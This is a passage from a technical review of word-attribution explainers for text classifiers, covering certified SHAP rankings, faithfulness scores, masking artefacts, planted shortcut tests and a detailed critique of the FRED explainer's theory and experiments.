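samples for each, where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for $\alpha=0.05$. With variances of 1/4, a gap of 0.05 needs about 770 samples and a gap of 0.01 about 19,200. No number is enough for a tie. In the running example one can certify that "very" and "good" are the top two words, but a certificate that put either of them first would be an error.

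Sampling more and retesting until the ranking passes gives a false ranking more chances to pass. The final check in Alibi's version of Anchors has the same fault. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test designed for repeated testing as samples accumulate. When the test fails to separate two features, StableSHAP discards their samples and draws new ones.

The argument for StableSHAP seems incomplete. Fresh samples make the attempts independent, but the chance of an error still grows with each one. If two features are tied and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly ranking one above the other, the chance of at least one error in five attempts is 41%. In the experiments, which capped the number of samples, the error rates stayed within their limits, though some reached them. Both methods also assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed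 with known variances, which is only approximately true.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their procedures on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with 50 runs for each of 30 inputs. When they checked existing SHAP scores on a credit dataset at an error rate of 5%, they could not certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. SPRT-SHAP certified the unordered top five features on all five datasets, but their order on only one. An adapted version of LIME also kept its errors below the limits, but could not certify a top five on two datasets.

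They report no tests on text, where certification is likely to be harder because a long document contains many words with nearly equal scores. Certification also covers only the ranking of the explainer's target scores. For example, in the earlier review "slow but very good", enough sampling would certify "slow" as the top word by absolute Shapley value.

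## Faithfulness, and the problem of unnatural test texts

A certified ranking can still misdescribe the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) notes that a real model generally has no known correct explanation to check the ranking against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

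Asking whether people agree with an explanation doesn't solve this. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared several explainers in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. On film reviews, attention shares matched the human markings better than LIME did, but removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more. Some comparisons still confuse human agreement with faithfulness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) judges faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which depends on what people expect.

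### Scores based on removing words

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that have become standard. Let $f$ be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for document $x$, and let $E$ be the words in the explanation. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus E),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(E).$$

The first is the fall in confidence when one removes the explanation's words, so a high value is good. The second is the fall when one keeps only those words, so a low value is good, despite the name. For "food is very good" and the model that requires both "very" and "good", the scores are:

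| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 1 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 1 |
| "food" | 0 | 1 |
| All four words | 1 | 0 |

An explanation that selects the whole document gets perfect scores, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of equal length. For explainers that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

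A deletion curve tests the full ranking by removing words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotting the model's confidence against the share of words removed. A smaller area under the curve is better. The ranking "good, very, food, is" gives confidences of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and, with straight lines between the points, an area of 0.125. The ranking "food, is, very, good" gives 0.625. But "good, food, is, very" also gets 0.125, even though it puts a necessary word last. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds words in ranked order, so a larger area is better. On this measure, "good, very, food, is" gets 0.625 and "good, food, is, very" gets only 0.125.

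In *ERASER*, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, including 0.437 on a set of sentence pairs where a random ranking got 0.081. Part of this advantage is built in, because LIME and the comprehensiveness score both rely on deleting words and measuring how the model's confidence changes.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for explanations with high scores, usually allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search, which tries random word sets and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A more systematic local search did better still. LIME's lower scores may therefore be due more to how it uses its passes than to its word scores misdescribing the model.

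Some results are odd. On reports of clinical trials, LIME's average sufficiency was −16 percentage points, so BERT's confidence in its prediction was higher, on average, with only a fragment of the report than with all of it.

### The argument against fragments

Fragments like these are unlike the texts on which the model trained. A common objection is that one cannot tell whether confidence fell because information disappeared or because the text became strange. Hase and colleagues reject this version of the argument. For a single trained model, they say, there is no ambiguity, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. A model that found the altered text normal would be a different model. They offer a stronger argument instead:

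1. People take an explanation to show how the model learned from its training data to treat certain words as evidence.
2. Explainers compute their word scores from the model's outputs on texts with missing words, and faithfulness scores use such texts too.
3. Ordinary training data contain no such texts, so the outputs on them depend heavily on accidents, such as the random numbers with which training began, and on the designer's choice of settings.
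4. Explanations and faithfulness scores therefore partly reflect these accidents, while people read them as showing what the model learned.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the placeholder, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a confidence of 0.9, but one happens to give the placeholder 0.5 and the other 0.8. The importance score of "good", which is the drop in confidence when it is masked, is then 0.4 in one model and 0.1 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

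The third premise is a matter of degree. "UNK is very good" is close to an ordinary sentence, and a classifier may well handle it sensibly. A review missing most of its words is much less natural, and LIME and Anchors both remove about half of the words on average. The argument is therefore stronger against these explainers than against removing one word at a time.

The best evidence comes from Hase and colleagues, who added to each training batch a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of the words masked and the original label attached. When they removed random words from new texts, models trained this way were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones. The ranking of Anchors and LIME on sentence pairs also reversed. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency for the models trained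 on masked text (31.0 against 27.1).

This reversal shows that a ranking of explainers can depend on whether the model was trained on masked text, which users rarely know. Both rankings could still be correct for their own models, because the two sets of models may use words differently.

### Two replies

One solution is to train the model on masked texts so that they are no longer unusual to it. The method of Hase and colleagues lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Madsen and colleagues do something similar with RoBERTa. They mask half of each training batch, at random rates between 0% and 100%, and leave the other half intact. They then run a statistical test for whether the masked test texts are still unusual for the model, and count an explanation as faithful only if masking the words it marks as important hurts performance more than masking random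 words. On 16 datasets, explanation methods that use masking became consistently more faithful after this training.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful only if its word scores predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the text, within a specified tolerance, and the model was trained on texts changed in that way. LIME's explanation of an ordinary classifier cannot meet this definition, however well it predicts the effects of masking, because the classifier was not trained on masked texts.

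The drawback is that this explains a new model instead of the original. Training on masked copies with their original labels teaches a model to guess the label from whatever words remain. Take the earlier collection of two texts, "food is very good" and "service is rather slow". A model trained on masked copies would learn that "food UNK UNK UNK" is positive, because the only text containing "food" is positive. A positive score for "food" would be correct for this model, but not for the original one, which ignores the word.

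Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. They fit a linear map from the model's raw class scores to new ones, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs. The fitting problem is convex, so standard training finds the best possible map, but this guarantee covers only the fit. The method's aim is also questionable. In the running example, "food is very UNK" *should* lose its positive prediction, but the map is fitted to restore it. The map uses only the class scores, so in practice it probably does little more than remove a general bias towards one class. Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with medical exam questions, but their published test of whether it improves LIME and SHAP explanations used brain scans.

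The other reply is that these explainers describe the model's behaviour on masked text. If masking "good" lowers a model's output from 0.9 to 0.3, that is a fact about the model, and the concession by Hase and colleagues supports this view. The theorems also still hold on this view, since an anchor's precision is a true statement about masked copies whether or not anyone would write such texts. But the doctor in the flu example wants to know whether "sneeze" influenced the prediction for a real patient's record, not what the model does with a record full of placeholders. Inferring the first from the second requires an assumption that none of the theorems supplies. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can also exploit the difference between a model's behaviour on real and altered inputs to hide bias from LIME and SHAP.

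### Choosing what goes in the gap

Replacing the missing words with something less strange avoids retraining, but researchers don't agree on the best replacement. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa by removing random words and measuring accuracy. The two best methods were substituting BERT's mask token and setting the network's attention to exclude the missing positions. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse. Averaging predictions over words that a language model put in the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse, although it produces the most natural texts. Accuracy is a doubtful measure of naturalness here because a filled-in word brings its own meaning, and the prediction should change if "good" becomes "bad".

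A placeholder that works for one model can fail for another. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME did better on BERT with UNK than with the mask token in almost every setting. They suggest that this is because only UNK occurred during the final stage of training. For models that read text from left to right and never saw a mask token, an audit from November 2026 found lower comprehensiveness with the mask token than with deletion.

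Replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, as the original Anchors did, keeps the grammar mostly intact, but the substitutes have their own sentiment. If "food" becomes "disaster", the model's output may fall, and "food" will look important because of a word that was never in the review.

For each of 20 perturbations, *LIME-LLM* fixes which words stay and has the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replace the rest. It instructs the model to preserve the predicted class in half of the perturbations. In the other half, it instructs the model to push the text towards a different class, with a preference for replacing words that already seem important. A weighted linear regression then produces the word scores, as in LIME.

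The comparison used BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 each from film reviews, hateful or offensive posts and ungrammatical sentences. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a word marked by people ranks above an unmarked one, so random scores get 0.5:

| Explainer | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (library default for text) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
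| Integrated Gradients (uses the model's internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases by a language model) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These figures measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. Agreement is likely because a language model that has to change a text's class tends to replace the words a person would consider decisive, so the explanation partly reflects the language model rather than the classifier being explained.

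The results for LIME are also suspicious, because reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on hateful posts, better than LIME-LLM on both. Possible causes are a reversed sign in the baseline and the kernel width, which the paper gives as 0.75, while LIME's default for text is 25. The claimed improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME is therefore weak evidence for LIME-LLM, and the smaller lead over Integrated Gradients is more informative.

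LIME-LLM needs one call to the language model per explanation and took about 58 minutes for the 150 texts. LLiMe took 11 hours and failed to explain 86% of the hateful posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

### Whether the theorems survive

Training a model on masked text, or correcting its outputs, doesn't change how the explanation methods sample texts. All the theorems about LIME, SHAP and Anchors that hold for any model therefore still hold, but the explanations they cover are now of the retrained or corrected model.

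Much of the theory of LIME still holds if LIME chooses positions as usual but replaces the word at each one with a random word of the same part of speech. The copies are still independent and the outputs still bounded, so the scores converge. The general formula for the target also holds, with the model's output averaged over the possible substitutes. In the running example, the targets stay at 5/12 and −1/12 as long as no substitute is "very" or "good". The result for linear models changes, because the substitutes also contribute to the output.

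For Anchors, Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the error in an estimated precision if the copies are independent, whichever sampler is used. But the theorem that an exhaustive search leaves out words the model ignores no longer holds in general. For example, protecting "food" can raise the precision by keeping "disaster" out of the copies, even if the model ignores "food".

Filling in removed words with a language model causes another problem, because the new words depend on the ones that remain. This is the conditional value function from the discussion of Shapley values, with probabilities from the language model instead of the text collection. Words that the classifier ignores can therefore again get non-zero scores, even though Shapley's axioms still apply.

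The convergence proof for LIME does not cover LIME-LLM, and *LIME-LLM* offers no theorem of its own. The method generates all 20 perturbations from one prompt, so they are not independent, and it chooses which words to replace partly by how important they already seem. Twenty perturbations are also too few to determine the scores of a text with 20 or more distinct words, because the regression then has more unknowns than observations and the scores depend partly on the penalty term.

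### Planting the answer

One way to get a known answer for a realistic model is to put it there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) describe such a test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real training texts and let the tokens determine the label. These altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three types of shortcut:

- With a single token, "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
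- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" count only if a third special token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the one that comes first gives the class.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

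Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three gradient-based methods on BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Gradients measure how fast the output changes with each word's embedding. The table gives the share of shortcut tokens ranked at the top for IMDB film reviews. LIME used 3,000 perturbations made with the UNK token. Integrated Gradients used the model's raw scores, with the mask token as its reference point for BERT and UNK for the LSTM.

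| Explainer | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

On the LSTM, all four methods look perfect when the shortcut is a single token. For an ordered pair, gradient times input is narrowly the best and gradient size is the worst. For a token in context, gradient times input is the worst. On BERT, gradient size, the simplest method, is the best throughout. LIME is never the worst, but it misses between a fifth and a third of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. With only 100 perturbations, its result for the ordered pair on BERT drops from 0.71 to 0.44.

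Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little. A larger limitation is that planted tokens are unusually clear evidence. Madsen and colleagues object that the results depend too much on the model and task to carry over to the models and datasets of interest. That seems right for the rankings. The failures are more useful, since there is little reason to trust an explainer on subtler shortcuts if it misses half of a two-token one.

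### Audits from 2026

The newest audit that includes LIME and SHAP covers decision models, which are language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) explained the outputs of six of these models on 60 sentence pairs and 40 invented emergency-room notes.

KernelSHAP's average comprehensiveness was between 0.48 and 0.60. Applying it to log-odds instead of probabilities made no significant difference. On the one model for which Delaunay plotted full curves, LIME and both versions of SHAP beat scores from removing one word at a time. But those one-word scores agreed best with the planted clinical signs, much as attention agreed best with people in *ERASER*. The additive scores also predicted the models' behaviour poorly. On yes-or-no questions about sentence pairs,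 the regression behind KernelSHAP had a median $R^2$ of only 0.028 for probabilities. The top-ranked words can still be the right ones, but adding up their scores is not a reliable way to predict what happens when several words are removed.

Delaunay also planted rules, this time in the question and not in the training data. One rule told the model to classify a patient as needing immediate care if the note mentioned "saffron". Among cases where the models obeyed, the share of trigger words that the explainers ranked at the top was:

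| Rule | One word removed at a time | LIME | KernelSHAP, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two triggers | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three triggers | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two triggers | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

When either trigger is enough, removing one changes almost nothing. LIME probably suffers because it gives most weight to copies that have lost few words, in which at least one trigger usually remains. SHAP finds the triggers but gives them equal scores whether the rule needs both or only one. Four runs of the model can settle that question. With $v$ as the model's output when only the listed words are present, one computes

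$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\emptyset),$$

which is 1 for the rule that needs both "very" and "good", and −1 for the rule that needs either. The sign was correct in 98% to 100% of Delaunay's cases, although this test used the known triggers.

The signs of the interactions between words can matter more than the word scores. Delaunay asked four other language models, which had not seen the rule, to predict a decision model's answers to 55 new notes. The largest, Gemma4-31B, got 80% right both with no explanation and with SHAP scores. When it also received the interaction signs, it got 98%. A second model improved from 75% to 96%, but the other two hardly improved.

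Tests that remove text are harder to interpret when the model writes its own answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* points out that a language model can produce plausible text from memory even without the sentences it had relied on, which limits how high comprehensiveness scores can go. The size of the change also matters. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) examined edits that other researchers had used to test explanations written by language models. More than half were too weak to give the model a reason to change its answer, so an unchanged answer was no evidence against the explanation. Their study concerns written reasoning, but word scores have the same problem whenever a test replaces a word with a near-synonym.

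SHAP also did poorly in a test that changed the model's internal state instead of its input text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effect of changing each one. For a linear classifier that read these features, the correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effect and −0.054 for its direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

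## FRED, an explainer designed to have provable behaviour

Lopardo and colleagues proposed FRED (Faithful and Robust Explainer for textual Documents) to address the lack of mathematical foundations they had criticised. It looks for the smallest set of words whose removal noticeably lowers the model's confidence. This definition is simple enough to allow exact results about transparent models, some stronger than anything proved for LIME or Anchors. But one of the published results is wrong at FRED's default setting, and the experiments don't support the claim that its explanations are much more faithful than those of competing methods.

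### The drop in prediction

FRED makes random copies of the document, masking each occurrence of each word independently with probability 1/2, and runs the model on all of them. For a candidate set of words $c$, it compares the average output over all copies $x$ with the average over the copies that lack every word in $c$:

$$\Delta_c=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(x)\mid c\notin x\big].$$

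The explanation is the shortest $c$ for which $\Delta_c\ge\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[f(x)]$. With the default $\varepsilon=0.15$, masking the explanation must lower the average output by at least 15%.

The algorithm tries single words first, then pairs, and so on up to ten words. At each length it takes the candidate with the largest drop, and it stops as soon as that drop passes the threshold. If no set passes, it returns the best one it has found. All candidates share the same copies, so, unlike in Anchors, testing more of them doesn't require more runs of the model.

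In the running example, where the average output is 1/4, masking different words has these effects:

| Words masked | Average output | Drop | Share of the average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "food" or "is" | 1/4 | 0 | 0% |
| "very" or "good" | 0 | 1/4 | 100% |
| "very" and "good" | 0 | 1/4 | 100% |

FRED returns either "very" or "good", because removing one of them is enough to change the prediction, while Anchors returns both words. Both explanations are correct, since FRED looks for necessary words and Anchors looks for sufficient ones.

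This definition comes from the revised paper of April 2024, which fixed a problem with the threshold by measuring the drop from the average. The first version, which Lopardo and colleagues posted in October 2023, measured the drop from the output on the full document. That output is 1 in the running example, and copies without "food" average 1/4, so even "food" had a drop of 3/4 and passed the threshold. The algorithm would still have preferred "very" or "good", but the threshold had no effect.

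The revised definition still doesn't guarantee that removing the explanation changes the prediction on the actual document. Suppose the model needs only one of "very" and "good". The average output is then 3/4, and masking "good" lowers it to 1/2, a loss of one third. FRED therefore returns one word at the default threshold, although the model still labels "food is very UNK" positive. A stricter threshold gives a clearer contrast with Anchors:

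| The model needs | Anchors | FRED, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | FRED, $\varepsilon=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" and "good" | Both words | Either word | Either word |
| "very" or "good" | Either word | Either word | Both words |

At 0.9, FRED's answers are the reverse of those from Anchors, and each answer gives the user some information about how the two words combine. At the default value, FRED gives the same answer for both models.

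### Word scores and counterfactual examples

FRED also scores each word by the drop for that word alone. In the running example, "very" and "good" score 1/4 each, while "food" and "is" score 0, so the scores show the second necessary word, which the set leaves out. If no word repeats, these scores are exactly half the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to copies of the text in which each word is masked with probability 1/2, with all copies weighted equally. They are also half the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset of the other words the same weight.

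A word that the model ignores always has a target score of zero under masking, which is not true of LIME. But the scores don't add up to the model's output, and they miss some of the same effects that Shapley values miss. For example, if a model given "never fails to impress" returns 1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and 0 otherwise, its average output is 1/2. The average stays at 1/2 when either word is masked and rises to 1 when both are. No set of words has a positive drop, so FRED can't select any, even though masking "never" in the original sentence changes the prediction.

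Repeated words also make the scores misleading. In the earlier review, "very" occurs five times and "good" once, and the model requires at least one of each. Masking "good" lowers the average output by 31/64, while masking one "very" lowers it by 1/64. The model depends equally on the two words, but someone reading the scores would conclude that "good" matters 31 times as much as any "very".

For classifiers, FRED adds counterfactual examples, which are the copies with the fewest changed words among those that the model puts in a different class. They can make up for the failure on "never fails to impress", because a few thousand copies of a four-word text will almost certainly include the one that masks only "never". They work less well on longer texts. With 3,000 copies of a 100-word document, even the least altered copy will typically have about 33 words masked, and with a 230-word film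 review, about 90. Such a copy may be put in a different class, but it changes far more words than the smallest change that would have the same effect.

### Masking words or reversing them

Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that replacing words with UNK produces texts unlike the training data. Their alternative, FRED-pos, replaces words with ones of opposite sentiment. They also considered using BERT to fill the gaps, as Anchors can, but found that this was very slow and often still produced meaningless sentences.

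Masking compares "good" with no word at all, while reversal compares it with an opposite such as "bad". Suppose a linear model adds 0.2 for "good" and subtracts 2 for "bad". The drop for "good" is 0.1 under masking but 1.1 under reversal, and most of the second figure comes from the model's weight for "bad", which isn't in the review. Even a word with no effect on the model's output can get a high score under reversal if its opposite affects the output. The propositions about FRED assume masking, so they don't cover FRED-pos.

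### How many copies are enough

Lemma 1 in the paper shows that, for any fixed candidate, the estimated drop converges to its target as the number of copies grows. As with LIME, this follows from the law of large numbers and holds for large neural networks too, but the lemma gives no convergence rate.

Lemma 2 is the basis for FRED's sample size. A given set of $\ell$ words is missing from a copy with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $n$ copies include at least one without it with probability $\alpha$ if

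$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-2^{-\ell})}.$$

For ten words and $\alpha=0.95$ this gives 3,067, which the paper rounds to 3,000. The lemma is correct but asks for very little, because one copy is enough to produce an estimate and far too few to produce a good one. The 738 copies that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of 0.05 must all lack the candidate set:

| Words in the set | Copies without them, out of 3,067 | Total copies needed |
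|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,534 | 1,476 |
| 2 | 767 | 2,952 |
| 3 | 383 | 5,904 |
| 5 | 96 | 23,616 |
| 10 | 3 | 755,712 |

FRED's sample size is therefore adequate for single words and pairs, but about 250 times too small for sets of ten. If the average output of a yes-or-no model is 1/4, and ten particular words do not affect its output, there is a 42% chance that the model returns 0 on all three copies that lack those words. FRED's result would then wrongly indicate that masking them destroys the prediction.

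The search makes this worse because it picks the largest of many noisy estimates. A review of 26 words has about 5.3 million sets of ten words. The lemma's standard allows 5% of these sets to have no copy, and many others will look important by chance.

The word scores have much better theoretical support, and the paper understates this. Because each score is a difference between averages rather than a regression coefficient, Hoeffding's inequality applies almost directly. For a 35-word document, about 2,900 copies are enough to estimate the average output without each word to within 0.05, with roughly 95% confidence that all 35 estimates are that accurate. LIME may well do just as well in practice, but FRED's scores, unlike LIME's, have a usable guarantee for any model with outputs between 0 and 1.

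### Linear models

For a linear model on TF-IDF, the drop has an exact formula in terms of the coefficients $\lambda_j$ and the word weights $v_j$. If the candidate masks $c_j$ occurrences of word $j$, then

$$\Delta_c=\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_jv_jc_j .$$

Each masked occurrence contributes half of $\lambda_jv_j$, since a random copy would omit it half the time anyway. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that FRED never selects words with negative coefficients and adds words in decreasing order of $\lambda_jv_j$ until it reaches the threshold.

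The order is the same as for Anchors, but the result for FRED needs no normal approximation. It assumes exact drops and a positive average score.

The proof covers only the model's raw score, but the conclusion also holds for the confidence of a logistic model. Suppose one occurrence has a larger $\lambda_jv_j$ than another. Masking the larger one and letting the smaller one be masked at random can never give a higher score than doing the reverse, whatever happens to the rest of the document. Confidence rises with the score, so masking the larger one always lowers the average confidence by more.

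Exact drops also break some of the ties that make Anchors arbitrary. In the earlier review with seven positive words, FRED applied to the logistic confidence needs two words to pass the 15% threshold, and with exact drops it would always choose the two with the largest contributions. When it estimates the drops from 3,000 copies, it often chooses a different pair, because the averages for the best and worst pairs differ by less than 0.01 and sampling alone gives each estimate a standard error of about 0.007.

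The limit of ten words can also prevent FRED from reaching its threshold. If 100 words contribute equally to a linear score with no intercept, each accounts for 1% of the average, so reaching the 15% threshold would require removing 15 words. FRED would return ten words that lower the average by only 10%, and a user who sees only the list can't tell that the threshold was missed.

Under masking, the shortest set of words that reaches the threshold never contains a word that the model ignores, because leaving that word out would shorten the set without changing the drop. This holds for any model, not just linear ones, provided that exact drops are available and some set reaches the threshold. It avoids the problem that the exhaustive version of Anchors has with models that ignore every word, since a single ignored word has a drop of zero and can't reach the threshold.

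### The result for rules is wrong at the default threshold

The other proposition concerns models that return 1 exactly when several given words are all present. Lopardo and colleagues call these words shortcuts, after the planted tokens of Bastings and colleagues. According to the proposition, if the required words occur different numbers of times and the rarest occurs $m$ times, FRED's explanation consists of all $m$ occurrences of that word, up to the limit of ten. Lopardo and colleagues call this reassuring, because the prediction changes exactly when every occurrence of a required word is removed.

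The proposition fails in a small case. Suppose the model outputs 1 only when both "good" and "very" are present, and "good" occurs twice and "very" three times. A random copy keeps at least one "good" with probability 3/4 and at least one "very" with probability 7/8, so the average output is 21/32. If one "good" is masked, the other survives with probability 1/2, and the average falls by one third to 14/32. This drop is more than double the default threshold, so FRED stops after selecting one "good", although under the proposition it should select both.

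The mistake is in the step from the proof to the claim. The appendix correctly shows that, for any number of words up to $m$, the best choice is to take them all from the rarest required word. But FRED doesn't continue to the set with the largest possible drop. It stops at the first length that passes the threshold, and the proof never brings the threshold in. Masking $k$ of the $m$ occurrences removes a share

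$$\frac{2^k-1}{2^m-1}$$

of the average output. The proposition is therefore true only if $\varepsilon$ is larger than this share for $k=m-1$:

| Occurrences of the rarest required word | Occurrences FRED selects at $\varepsilon=0.15$ | $\varepsilon$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.48 |

A threshold of 0.5 is enough for any number of occurrences up to ten. Adopting it would be an easy fix, but on linear models it would make the explanations longer or leave more of them below the threshold.

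The error does limited harm if the user only wants to know which word is important, since FRED still picks the right one. It is more serious if the user expects that removing the words in the explanation will change the prediction, because the model still returns 1 when one of the two "good"s is masked.

### What the experiments show

Lopardo and colleagues compared both versions of FRED with LIME, SHAP and Anchors on restaurant, Yelp and IMDb reviews and on tweets labelled for hate speech. The models they explained were logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They conclude that FRED produces "significantly more faithful explanations than the others".

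The following figures are for RoBERTa, with standard deviations across reviews in brackets. Higher comprehensiveness is better.

| Explainer | Restaurants: share of words | Restaurants: comprehensiveness | IMDb: share of words | IMDb: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED, masking | 12.7% | 0.548 (0.49) | 6.9% | 0.249 (0.43) |
| FRED-pos | 12.7% | 0.542 (0.49) | 3.8% | 0.209 (0.40) |
| LIME | 12.7% | 0.528 (0.50) | 3.8% | 0.219 (0.41) |
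| SHAP | 12.7% | 0.323 (0.46) | 3.8% | 0.149 (0.35) |
| Anchors | 12.6% | 0.538 (0.50) | 3.7% | 0.228 (0.42) |

On restaurant reviews, FRED leads LIME by 0.02. RoBERTa's confidence is usually close to 0 or 1, so this gap amounts to about two reviews in 100. Each average covers 100 reviews, so a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a standard error of about 0.05. The paper reports no significance test, and the difference is unlikely to be statistically significant.

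On IMDb the lead is larger, but FRED used nearly twice as many words, and masking more words generally lowers confidence further. The researchers set LIME and SHAP to match the word count of FRED-pos rather than that of the masking version. FRED-pos, the fairer comparison, did slightly worse than both LIME and Anchors. On comprehensiveness, FRED-pos beat LIME in three of the six comparisons in the main text and lost in the other three.

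FRED's lead over SHAP on restaurant reviews is too large to be chance. It may not be evidence against Shapley values, though, because the researchers ran the SHAP library with its default settings, which for text normally means the hierarchical grouping described earlier. That grouping is deterministic, which is a more likely reason for SHAP's perfect agreement between runs on short texts than the one the researchers give, an exhaustive search over all subsets of words. SHAP also agreed perfectly on IMDb reviews, where such a search would be far too slow.

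FRED's best results are on the deletion curve, which doesn't depend on the length of the explanation. For RoBERTa on IMDb, the area under the curve was 0.204 for FRED, 0.295 for LIME and 0.475 for SHAP, where lower is better. Either FRED or its variant FRED-pos came first in all six main comparisons. The appendix results are less favourable. With a random forest on IMDb, for example, SHAP scored 0.821 and LIME 0.861, against 0.904 for FRED and 0.870 for FRED-pos. The test also suits FRED, because both its scores and the curve come from masking words with UNK. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that FRED ranks words well for RoBERTa.

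The IMDb tests provide little evidence about long documents, because the researchers used the first 100 positively classified reviews ranked by length, apparently the shortest. With DistilBERT, FRED selected 38.7% of the words on average. If the usual limit of ten words applied, those reviews had only about 26 words. The tests therefore can't establish the claim in the first version of the paper that FRED performs better on larger documents.

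### Agreement between runs

FRED is meant to be robust, which Lopardo and colleagues measure as agreement between repeated runs. For DistilBERT on IMDb, agreement was 0.602 for FRED and 0.897 for LIME. This gap is weaker evidence against FRED than it appears, because the model's accuracy on those reviews was 0.500, no better than guessing. The researchers had used a general-purpose version without training it for sentiment. Masking words barely affected its output, and comprehensiveness was 0.020 for FRED and 0.019 for LIME. If no ten words can lower the average by 15%, FRED falls back on whichever set looks best in the sample, and that set will change from run to run.

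FRED also does worse on most of the models that had learned the task, which are a fairer test. For logistic regression on IMDb, with an accuracy of 0.710, agreement was 0.595 for FRED and 0.950 for LIME. FRED selected 29% of the words there, or about eight in a 26-word review, and all eight are missing together from only about 12 of 3,000 copies. Across the paper's 16 pairings of model and dataset at a masking probability of 1/2, agreement was higher for LIME in 12, higher for FRED in three, and tied in one. One of the three was RoBERTa on IMDb, where FRED scored 0.864 and LIME 0.810, and where most explanations were probably only one or two words long.

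The paper also reports runs with a masking probability of 0.1, which keeps the copies much closer to the original. This would make the counterfactual examples more useful, but the reasoning behind the sample size no longer applies, because a given pair of words is missing from only one copy in 100, and a given set of ten from one in ten billion. For logistic regression on IMDb, agreement fell further, to 0.465.

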